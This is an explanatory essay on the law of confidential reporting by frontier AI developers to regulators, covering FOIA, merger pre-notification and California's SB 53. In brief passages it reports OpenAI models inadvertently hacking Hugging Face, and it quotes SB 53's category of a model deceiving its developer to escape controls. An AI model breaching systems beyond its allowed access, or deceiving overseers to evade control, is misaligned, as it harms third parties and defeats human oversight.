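# Confidential disclosure channels between AI developers and regulators

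## What developers know and how the law treats business secrets

A confidential disclosure channel is an arrangement through which a company gives a public body information that it must not publish, with rules on who may see the information and what officials may do with it. Drug makers, merging companies and exporters of sensitive goods have long dealt with governments through such channels. Governments are now building similar ones for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models (several laws set the threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations). The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, test them before any outsider can, so they usually learn first what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it.

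### A discovery before release

In the spring of 2026, the developer Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

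Anthropic then told different groups different things. It reported flaws to the people who maintain the affected software. It gave about fifty companies and organisations access to the model so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials on everything the model could do, including attacks, before giving any outside access. It also held talks with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and with CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. For the public, it published an announcement, details of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed and, for many others, a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can check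 that it matches the earlier hash.

Two things made the decision harder than this list suggests. First, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the government it was briefing. It had refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk. Second, part of the news was already out. Fortune (2026) had reported in March that a draft blog post describing the model and the company's fears about it was in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store.

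The problem returned in December in a more serious form. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with its rival OpenAI, said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic had openly described its attacks on two other cryptographic schemes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks affected no system in actual use.

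### Four kinds of sensitive information

A full report on a model like Mythos Preview would contain four kinds of information, and a rule that protects one kind well can be useless for another.

Trade secrets, the most familiar kind of business secret, are commercially valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For a frontier developer, they cover training methods, the choice of data and the design of the model. The threat is that a competitor will obtain them. *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (Notter, 2026) describes how a California jury convicted a former Google engineer of trade secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. A trade secret may keep its value for years but permanently loses it once a rival reads it, so the owner needs long-lasting secrecy, a bar on officials using one company's data for another's benefit, and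 compensation if the government breaks its word.

Hazardous detail, such as a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in), threatens other people far more than it threatens the company, so the company's consent does not make it safe to publish. Such material needs secure storage and very few readers, but it also has to quickly reach whoever can repair the flaw. Once the flaw is repaired, most of the need for secrecy is gone. A developer may also worry about how the recipient will use the material, since, as Nextgov points out, US agencies are known to stockpile exploits for their own future use.

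Developers also know facts that count against them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's admission in August that it could have reacted sooner. Keeping such an admission from the public does little for a company that mainly fears the regulator seeing it. A use restriction would help, because it limits what the government may do with the information, for instance by barring it as grounds for a fine. But this is also the information that the public has the strongest claim to see, so any such bargain is contentious.

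Finally, market-moving plans are sensitive for days or weeks. A release date loses its trading value once it is announced, so an embargo and a ban on trading by those who know it are enough. After the March leak, shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 6 per cent at the market open, according to *AI's Next Shock*, from the investor feed Longport. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cybersecurity shares soared and bitcoin plunged during the encryption warnings in December. Any official who knew a week early could have made a lot of money, although US law already forbids federal employees to trade on what they learn at work.

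### Exemption 4 and the meaning of "confidential"

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A developer's report becomes such a record once an agency holds it. Companies usually rely on Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets, as well as confidential or legally privileged information that is "commercial or financial" and that the agency "obtained from a person" outside the government.

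Courts read the trade secret half of the exemption narrowly. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA traces this to a 1983 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes over federal agencies. That court limited the term to secrets directly related to making a product. In 2001 it held that facts about an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. By that reasoning, a training recipe is probably a trade secret, but a test of what the finished model can do probably is not. Much of a frontier model report would therefore depend on the other half of the exemption for protection.

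The long dispute over this exemption was about the meaning of "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a case about the finances of businesses operating in national parks, the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Lawyers disputed that standard for decades. In *The Case Against National Parks*, Maier (1983) called the exemption "a frequent battleground".

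The same court narrowed the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a dispute over safety reports that a nuclear utilities' industry body had voluntarily given the regulator. The judges kept the harm test for information that companies had to provide. Information that companies volunteered was confidential if they did not customarily publish it, whether or not its release would hurt them. An agency that could have ordered a company to report therefore had a reason to ask it to volunteer the information instead, because information provided under an order had weaker protection from release.

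In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the harm test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. Justice Gorsuch wrote for a six-justice majority, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. He found that dictionaries from the 1960s defined "confidential" as private or secret, without mentioning competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least where the owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and provides it to the government "under an assurance of privacy", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) raised the possibility that companies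 would now supply information more willingly. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm because without it, government and business could keep a record from the public whenever both wanted to.

*Argus Leader* also reduced the advantage of reporting voluntarily. For both compelled and voluntary reports, judges in Washington, D.C. now tend to apply the *Critical Mass* test of whether the company customarily keeps the information private. *Argus Leader* left other questions open, including several that matter for AI.

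The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must have promised secrecy. Lower courts disagree, but in the rulings that the Department of Justice collects, companies lose when an agency had warned them that it would publish the information. A sentence on a reporting form may therefore determine whether a submission is protected. Harm also matters again, because since 2016 FOIA has required agencies to foresee harm to a protected interest before they withhold a record. The federal appeals court in New York reads this as commercial or financial harm to the submitter, while a trial court in northern California considers the loss of privacy sufficient.

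It is also unclear whether Exemption 4 covers the results of tests that the government runs itself. In 1969 a court held that it did not cover the results of Veterans Administration staff testing hearing aids on government equipment, because those results were not "obtained from a person". In 2004 a different court protected what government inspectors had observed about the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins. CAISI tests models that developers lend to it, so someone requesting its results would cite the 1969 ruling, and a developer who wanted them withheld would cite the 2004 ruling.

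Facts that count against a company have the weakest claim to protection under Exemption 4. They must be "commercial" to qualify, and a Washington trial court ruled in 2013 that a company's embarrassment does not make them so. Courts have disagreed about information on how companies police themselves. One judge protected a description of a company's compliance programme in 2018, but another in 2021 refused to treat the design and repair of Volkswagen's programme as commercial on the evidence before the court. It is therefore unclear whether a developer's account of why its safeguards failed would qualify. Exemption 4 also fits hazardous details poorly, because its test does not consider danger to third parties. An agency's better ground for withholding them is Exemption 1, which covers properly classified national security information.

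### Secrecy by statute

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave officials no discretion over withholding or set out particular criteria for withholding or types of matter to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 expressly. Congress has passed such a statute for merger filings, among others.

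Exemption 3 protects a company better than Exemption 4 does. Under Exemption 4, the agency has to prove for each record, with sworn evidence if the case goes to court, that the information is commercial, came from outside the government and was kept private by its owner. Under Exemption 3, it has to show only that a qualifying statute exists and covers the record, and the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule does not apply. Congress can also write the statute to cover information that Exemption 4 handles badly, such as a safety failure or the government's own test results. But Congress has to pass that statute, so a developer does not get this protection just by reporting under an executive order or an informal agreement.

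Both exemptions deal with requests for records. Leaks by officials fall under the Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work" without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from the job. The wording is broad, but prosecutors must prove that the employee knew that official policy or law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act does not apply to state employees, so the protection of a report to California depends on California law.

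The Trade Secrets Act matters more in combination with Exemption 4 than as a threat to leakers. FOIA exemptions are optional, so an agency may choose to release an exempt record. FOIA Update's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explains that the Act removes that choice for business information. Companies have gone further and argued that the Act is itself an Exemption 3 statute, but the Department of Justice disagreed and the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in 1987. In the same ruling, the court treated the Act as at least as broad as Exemption 4. That may no longer be true, because *Argus Leader* widened the exemption. If so, an agency could lawfully either withhold or publish information that the exemption covers but the Act does not.

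### Stopping a release, or being paid for it

*Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) determines what a company can do when an agency decides to publish its information. Chrysler, a military supplier, had filed reports on its employment of women and minorities, and it sued when the agency holding them proposed to release them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that FOIA was "purely a disclosure statute" that gave Chrysler no right to block the release, and that the Trade Secrets Act gave it no right to sue. But a company can bring a "reverse FOIA" suit, which asks a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Under that act, a release that breaches the Trade Secrets Act is unlawful. The court normally looks only at the record the agency compiled, as the Third Circuit noted in *Chrysler Corporation v. Schlesinger* when the case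 came back to it, so a developer has to put its reasons for secrecy in writing early. A reverse FOIA suit can't prevent a leak, because the company gets no advance notice of one.

If the secret does get out, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) governs whether the government must pay. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to register pesticides, and the agency could publish some of it and use it to judge rivals' applications. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, which the government may not take without compensation. Everything then turned on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

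- Before October 1972 the pesticide law was silent. The Trade Secrets Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality", as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* puts it, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From 1972 to 1978 the law let applicants mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from publishing them or using them for competitors. Breaking that promise, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* explains, would violate the owner's right to exclude others.
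- After 1978 a new law spelled out when the agency could use or publish data. A company that knew those terms and still applied for registration had accepted them.

A legislature can therefore set demanding terms for future reports with little risk of owing compensation, but it may have to pay if it breaks a promise of secrecy already given. It is less certain how far this applies to AI. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in exchange for its data. A developer that uses a model only inside the company currently needs no permission, so a law that made it report and let the government publish its secrets would look less like a bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a government benefit like the one in *Monsanto*, which it distinguished as a case about hazardous products. A government's lawyers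 would presumably argue that frontier models should be treated as hazardous products too.

Britain and the European Union protect the same interests but leave more room to weigh them against the public interest. Section 43 of the UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers trade secrets and commercial harm, subject to a public interest test. Sections 41 and 44 carry no such test. Section 41 covers information given in confidence, although the law of confidence has its own public interest defence. Section 44, the counterpart of Exemption 3, covers information that another statute forbids officials to release. In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 requires the institutions to refuse access to documents where release would undermine commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A developer that reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose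 models, therefore faces a balancing test that Exemption 4 does not contain. The EU treaties also bind officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave office.

### Five views of frontier model reporting

People who agree that governments need this information have proposed five main ways to get it. Under the merger model, developers would file a standard set of facts before a defined step, such as a release, and wait a fixed time before taking it. Under the drug approval model, a developer could not release an AI model until the regulator had reviewed a full dossier of evidence. The export licence model treats frontier models as a security matter, so developers would need permission, and officials could refuse it without publishing their reasons. With shielded voluntary sharing, developers would report what they choose, with a legal guarantee that the government will not use the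 reports to regulate or punish them. Under the publication model, developers would disclose information publicly by default and have to justify each thing they withhold.

Supporters and critics of confidential disclosure disagree about whether companies report more honestly in confidence, whether a regulator can check a report that outsiders cannot read, and whether governments can keep the information secret.

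## Compulsory filing before the event: the merger model

The merger model follows the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, which covers large mergers in the United States. The Act requires pre-notification, meaning that the companies must report a planned merger to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. They risk a fine for every day they are in breach. The system has been running since 1978.

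### Why Congress wanted notice in advance

Before 1976 the two agencies could challenge a merger, but companies often completed it before the agencies had time to study it. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies then sued to undo the deal, and consumers bore the harm while the case dragged on. Even when an agency proved the merger unlawful, it often could not get it reversed, because courts were reluctant to break up firms that had already combined. The Fifth Circuit's *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), a ruling on who may read merger filings, quotes a House committee's worry that the firms would by then be "hopelessly and irreversibly scrambled together". Congress wanted the government to have a real chance of getting an injunction before the firms reached that point.

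The argument also applies to AI, though more strongly to some steps than to others. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. If it instead runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off, although that does not undo harm already done. Advance notice also has a use that it lacks in merger law, which is to give the government time to repair its own systems before many people have a model that can break into common software.

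### From the filing to the end of the wait

The company's lawyers first check the size of the deal against thresholds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts each year for economic growth. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the current ones. Companies must file any deal that leaves the buyer holding more than $535.5 million of the other company's shares and assets. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, they must file only if one side has sales or assets of roughly $267.8 million or more and the other has $26.8 million or more. Smaller deals need no filing. Some larger ones are exempt, such as a purchase of up to 10 per cent of a company's shares made "solely for the purpose of investment". The filing fee runs from $35,000 to $2.46 million.

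Buyer and seller usually each complete a form about the deal, their businesses and their industries. The most revealing parts of the filing are the studies and reports that each company's officers or directors used to judge how the deal would affect competition, market shares and rivals. Executives wrote them to decide whether to buy, so they tend to be franker than anything a lawyer drafts for a regulator. Someone at each company must then certify that its filing is true, correct and complete. For a frontier developer, the equivalent documents would be the test results and risk assessments that its staff gave to whoever decided on a release.

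Once the agencies have the forms, a 30-day waiting period begins (15 days for a cash offer made directly to shareholders). The agencies can end it early. Either agency can also issue a "second request", a much larger demand for documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied, and only a federal court can extend the wait further. A company that considers the demand excessive can complain to a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

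These reviews often outlast the statutory periods, partly because companies agree to give the agencies extra time. Robinson (2026) reports in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* that the FTC and a group of states sued in December to block the uniform company Cintas from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion. Both companies had certified two months earlier that they had answered their second requests.

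The agencies must ask a federal court for an injunction to keep the companies from completing the merger while a case is decided. The Justice Department must also win the case in court, whereas the FTC can hold its own proceedings and order companies to abandon or undo a merger, subject to review by an appeals court. If neither agency acts, the companies may go ahead, but this does not count as approval. Under the statute, which GovInfo publishes, the government may still sue over the same merger at any later time. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from treating the end of the waiting period as an official finding that its model was safe, and would let the government act on what it learned later.

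A company that fails to comply and its officers, directors and partners can each face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The maximum normally rises every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 figure because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data needed to calculate the increase. Companies may fear delay more than the fine. If a company has failed substantially to comply, a court can order it to do so and must, in most cases, extend the waiting period until it does.

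The strongest argument for the merger model is this combination of duties. Every company above the threshold must file, so being candid does not put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Officials receive the basic facts without having to suspect anything first. Failing to file is itself an offence, so the government does not have to prove that the failure caused harm. Companies also have their own reason to answer quickly, because they want to close their deals.

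### The secrecy clause

Section 18a(h) of title 15 of the U.S. Code protects the sensitive plans that companies hand over. It exempts everything they file from FOIA and bars officials from making any of it public, with two exceptions. Officials may disclose material that is relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding, and they may share filings with Congress or its committees.

The Senate's version of the bill would have left the filings open to FOIA requests. Congress adopted the House version instead. Its sponsor, Peter Rodino, explained that nobody could force the agencies to release a filing, and that the agencies could not choose to release one. Under FOIA, the clause is an Exemption 3 statute.

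However, the clause contains no use restriction. The agencies may rely on a company's filing when they sue to stop its merger, and Congress intended them to. The clause therefore does not help a company whose main fear is the regulator.

The confidentiality of merger filings has a gap, because the agencies must publish a notice when they end a waiting period early. This can be a problem for parties that want to control when news of a deal comes out, according to JD Supra's *Confidentiality of HSR Submissions*. Companies can avoid the notice by not requesting early termination. In fiscal year 2025 they requested it in 911 deals, and the agencies agreed in 265. A developer with an unannounced model would face the same choice, since news of the filing alone could move share prices.

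Lawmakers who copied the clause into an AI statute would need to make at least one change. The clause covers material that companies have "filed", and the results of tests that CAISSI runs itself may not count as filed. Exemption 4 may not protect those results either.

### How the states lost access

In early 1984 the FTC was reviewing two huge oil mergers, Texaco's with Getty and Chevron's with Gulf. Several state attorneys general, who can also sue to stop unlawful mergers, asked to see the filings and promised to keep them confidential. FTC lawyers had granted such requests before, though the Justice Department never had. On 2 May the FTC's commissioners decided that the secrecy clause prohibited sharing the filings with the states. Texas sued over the Chevron filings. Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island sued over the Texaco filings, with Connecticut's attorney general,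 Joseph Lieberman, as the named plaintiff.

Both cases depended on whether a state official who promises secrecy is part of the "public". In *Mattox*, the Fifth Circuit held that because Congress had listed specific exceptions, it meant the ban to apply in all other cases. In *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), the Second Circuit found the wording less clear but reached the same result. The judges reasoned that Congress would not have needed an exception for itself if confidential sharing with officials did not count as making something public. They also thought Congress had designed a fast federal review, and doubted that it wanted the staffs of fifty attorneys general "sitting as oversight committees".

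Neither court had much evidence of what Congress wanted. The Fifth Circuit suggested that lawmakers may have feared that wider disclosure would discourage companies from filing promptly and fully, but it called the legislative history "skimpy". Rodino later wrote a letter saying that, as far as he remembered, Congress had not considered the question. The Second Circuit gave the letter little or no weight. The two rulings are therefore poor evidence that sharing filings with more officials makes companies less forthcoming.

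They are better evidence of how judges may read a secrecy clause that omits an important recipient. Congress has since added the Defense Department as a recipient. Since December 2023, according to a statutory note that CustomsMobile reproduces, companies whose merger needs a Defense Department review must send that department the same filing at the same time. An AI statute would need to name more recipients. If it copied the merger clause, a federal agency could not show a developer's report to a state regulator. On the Fifth Circuit's reading, the agency also could not warn software maintainers about a flaw described in the report unless the developer agreed.

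### Waivers and state filing laws

The states responded by asking the companies directly for their filings. The clause protects the companies that file, so they can waive it. Through their national association, the attorneys general set up a compact under which merging companies voluntarily give states their federal filings. FindLaw's *Hot Topics in Antitrust Review of Transactions* says that, in return, the state was supposed to keep the material confidential, ask for nothing beyond the federal second request, and keep to the federal waiting period. The article also says that in some deals states took the benefits and ignored the limits. In the 1990s, under Chairman Robert Pitofsky, the Federal Trade Commission also announced a policy of sharing more information with states investigating the same merger.

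A waiver depends on the company's consent, though, and the states still had no right to be told about a deal. When the New York State Bar Association considered whether New York should create its own filing duty, it found that no state had a full system comparable to the federal one. In 2025, Washington and Colorado adopted laws, based on a uniform text, that require some companies filing federally to send a copy of the form to the state's attorney general. The duty applies if the company has its main office in the state or has enough sales there of the goods or services involved in the deal. The state must keep the copy confidential, though it may share it with other states that have the same law, and it cannot make the companies wait before completing the deal.

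These laws avoid *Mattox* and *Lieberman* by having states get their own copy of the filing from the company. The federal clause restricts only what federal officials do with theirs. States could likewise get copies of federal AI model reports from developers, unless Congress prevented them. Each extra copy would also need protection, which matters more for a working exploit than for a market study.

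### The dispute over the form

WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) describes the FTC's October 2024 rule as the first major overhaul of the HSR form in more than 40 years. The new form took effect in February 2025 and required more information about the deal, the companies' structure and the markets where they compete, so that the agencies could identify troubling mergers within the first 30 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and others sued over the rule.

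On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. The statute lets the FTC demand what is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a merger may break the law. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*, the court held that the FTC had exceeded that power and had failed to show that the new form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. The FTC itself had estimated those costs at three times those of the old form.

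The judge paused the order for seven days, and the Fifth Circuit suspended it on 19 February, one day before the pause ran out (Mondaq, *HSR in Turmoil*). In March the Fifth Circuit let the order take effect. Companies went back to the old form, although the FTC said it would still accept the new one. The FTC's appeal was still pending when the agencies published their latest annual report. The agencies also asked for public comments on the form in March and are considering a new rule whatever the outcome of the appeal. In August, Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) advised companies to watch for a new rule.

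Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* points out that even without the new form, the agencies can still ask for the same information, either in a voluntary request by letter or in a second request, which companies must answer.

Outdated forms would be a bigger problem for AI than for mergers. Officials ran merger review for decades with a form they came to regard as inadequate, but a form for frontier models would go out of date within a year or two. An agency with the FTC's powers would have to defend every major revision in court. Like the FTC, it would have trouble proving its case, because it is hard to show what a form has failed to reveal. Congress could reduce the risk by listing the required contents in the statute and expressly allowing frequent updates. The agency could build evidence for revisions by recording, from the first filing, each case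 in which it later learned something important that the form had not asked about.

### Filings, investigations and penalties

Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Over ten years the number has ranged from 1,637 in 2020 to 3,520 in 2021. The preliminary count for fiscal year 2026 is 2,555, according to Robinson, but final counts can be lower (the final count for 2025 was about 4.5 per cent below the preliminary one).

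In 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into only 9.7 per cent of the deals they could examine further, and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1 per cent. The share receiving second requests has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 per cent for a decade. The largest deals get far more scrutiny. Of 19 worth over $10 billion, the agencies investigated ten and issued second requests in four. A regulator of frontier models would receive far fewer filings and could probably examine each one closely, so it would have less need for a form that picks out the worrying ones.

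The agencies took action against 18 mergers that year, and companies had reported 16 of them under the Act. The agencies credit the filing system with finding such cases, which is plausible. But officials naturally find most problems among the deals they see, so one can infer little from the figure about harmful mergers below the thresholds.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge the agencies' decisions. The law firm Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that the agencies issued formal statements on only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025. A frontier AI regulator that did the same could investigate a dangerous model and allow its release without ever explaining why.

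The agencies find missing filings by following the news and the trade press and by listening to competitors, customers and suppliers. Some companies report their own missed filings, and the agencies received 31 late "corrective" filings in 2025. The agencies generally seek no penalty for an inadvertent first offence if the company files promptly and has an acceptable explanation.

Penalties for the rest vary widely. Ryan Cohen, the head of the retailer GameStop, agreed to pay $985,320 for buying Wells Fargo shares without filing. The oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4 per cent of their $1.4 billion deal, because EP had let the buyers take control of much of its daily business before the waiting period ended. The private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million in a case over altered documents and missing filings, as reported in Claims Journal's *KKR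 to Pay $250 Million to Resolve DOJ Merger Filing Lawsuit* (2026). That settlement was still before the court in December.

### Finding the event in a model's life

A merger closes on a date the companies know well in advance, but the development of an AI model has no single equivalent event. The developer trains the model, tests it, uses it internally, offers it to a few customers, releases it and then keeps changing it. A duty to file before public release would come too late for some of the most important discoveries. Anthropic discovered what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and gave outsiders access to it, without a general release. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December were also discovered before any release.

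Merger law deals with gradual change by counting an investor's total holding, since an investor can build up a stake a few shares at a time. The investor must file when the holding reaches $133.9 million, $267.8 million and $1.339 billion, with further thresholds at 25 and 50 per cent of the voting shares. After each filing, the investor can generally keep buying up to the next threshold for five years. An AI law could likewise require a developer to file before a very large training run, before staff use the model in the company's ordinary work, and before outsiders get access. The developer would file again after a set amount of further training or a large jump on an agreed test.

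A filing threshold is harder to set for AI models than for mergers. Officials can count shares, and half the votes in a company normally means control of it. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and as methods improve, a smaller training run can produce a more capable model. The FTC raises its merger thresholds by formula as the economy grows, but a threshold based on computing power might have to come down over time, and someone would have to judge by how much.

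Internal use is harder still. XCL and its partners settled charges of what is known as gun jumping, and a developer would commit a similar offence if it used a model across the company while the government was still reviewing the filing. But the developer has to run the model to produce the test results in the filing. The law would therefore have to separate testing from use, perhaps by allowing safety tests and barring the model from writing the company's code or doing its research. Waiting would also be a greater burden than it is in most mergers. Two merging companies can keep operating separately for a month, whereas a developer would lose a month's work from its best model while competitors kept going.

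An exemption for "research" would be easy to abuse. Cohen's case depended on whether the exemption for shares bought purely as an investment applied to him. According to the government's complaint, it did not, because he intended to influence Wells Fargo's business decisions. Officials would have to ask similar questions about a developer's purposes, with less evidence.

A failure to file would also be harder to detect. Two large companies cannot hide a completed merger for long, but a model that a developer uses only internally may leave few traces for customers or journalists to notice. The agency would depend heavily on employees to report violations. The present merger penalty would also do little to deter a large developer, since a company that failed to file for a full year would be fined at most about $19.4 million.

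The biggest difference is what the government can do when the wait ends. The 30 days give the antitrust agencies time to go to court under a law that already forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. No federal statute sets a comparable standard for frontier models, so officials who read an alarming report would have few legal grounds to ask a court to stop the release. They could still use the time to repair vulnerable systems and press the developer to delay. A filing duty with a wait is enough for a warning system, but lawmakers who want to stop releases first have to decide which ones are unlawful.

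## Compulsory confidential reports on frontier AI so far

Governments have required frontier developers to file confidential reports, but none of the main American and European schemes makes developers wait after filing before they proceed, as merger law does. The US federal government started its scheme in 2023 and ended it less than fifteen months later. California, New York and Illinois then passed their own laws, and the European Union's rules are more detailed than any of these state laws.

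### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which California and New York later adopted. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until official guidance on testing existed, this requirement covered any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

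Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Critics objected that a law about military supply did not authorise continuing oversight of a commercial technology. The scheme ended before any court ruled on this.

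The same section contains a secrecy clause. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it reported unless the president finds that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison. This would have been simpler for a developer than Exemption 4, since it only had to ask, and the clause covers an embarrassing test result as fully as a training method. But the clause does not restrict how officials use the information.

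The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold if the run was under way or planned to start within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The quarterly schedule avoided the need to choose one event in a model's life, such as its release, to trigger a report. The reports would therefore have covered models still in training and models the company never meant to release. The proposal gave the bureau no power to delay or stop a model's training or release.

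President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had issued a final rule. Little is public about what companies reported in the meantime, so the scheme provides almost no evidence of whether confidential reports are candid. It does show that a reporting duty is easy to revoke when it depends on an executive order.

### Two confidential channels in California

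As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them that September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Much of the Act requires developers to publish documents, but it also sets up two confidential channels to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency.

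One channel is for critical safety incidents. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to.

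The definition of an incident is narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set it out shortly before the bill passed. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives the developer to escape its controls must be reported only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

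The other channel covers risks from internal use, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to use it. They must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule. The law does not specify how thorough an assessment must be. It does require these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage internal-use risk. This sets some minimum for what they must do, although they write the framework themselves.

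California's public records law does not apply to either kind of report. The exemption works like a federal Exemption 3 statute. Cal OES must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", but the California statute has no such rule for incident reports on other uses. The section that creates the two channels sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report.

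Cal OES and the state Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. California avoided the gap in the merger statute that kept state attorneys general from seeing federal filings. A report sent to a federal agency would lose some protection, because California's disclosure exemption does not bind the agency, which would need a FOIA exemption to withhold the report. The sharing clause does not mention the internal-use summaries.

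The law has no use restriction either. An honest incident report could reveal that a developer had broken its own published framework. That is a violation of the Act, which the Attorney General enforces, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe the internal-use summaries. By comparison, the penalties for failing to file a merger would exceed $1 million in 19 days.

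From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. Only a handful of companies meet the thresholds, so a description detailed enough to be useful could identify the developer.

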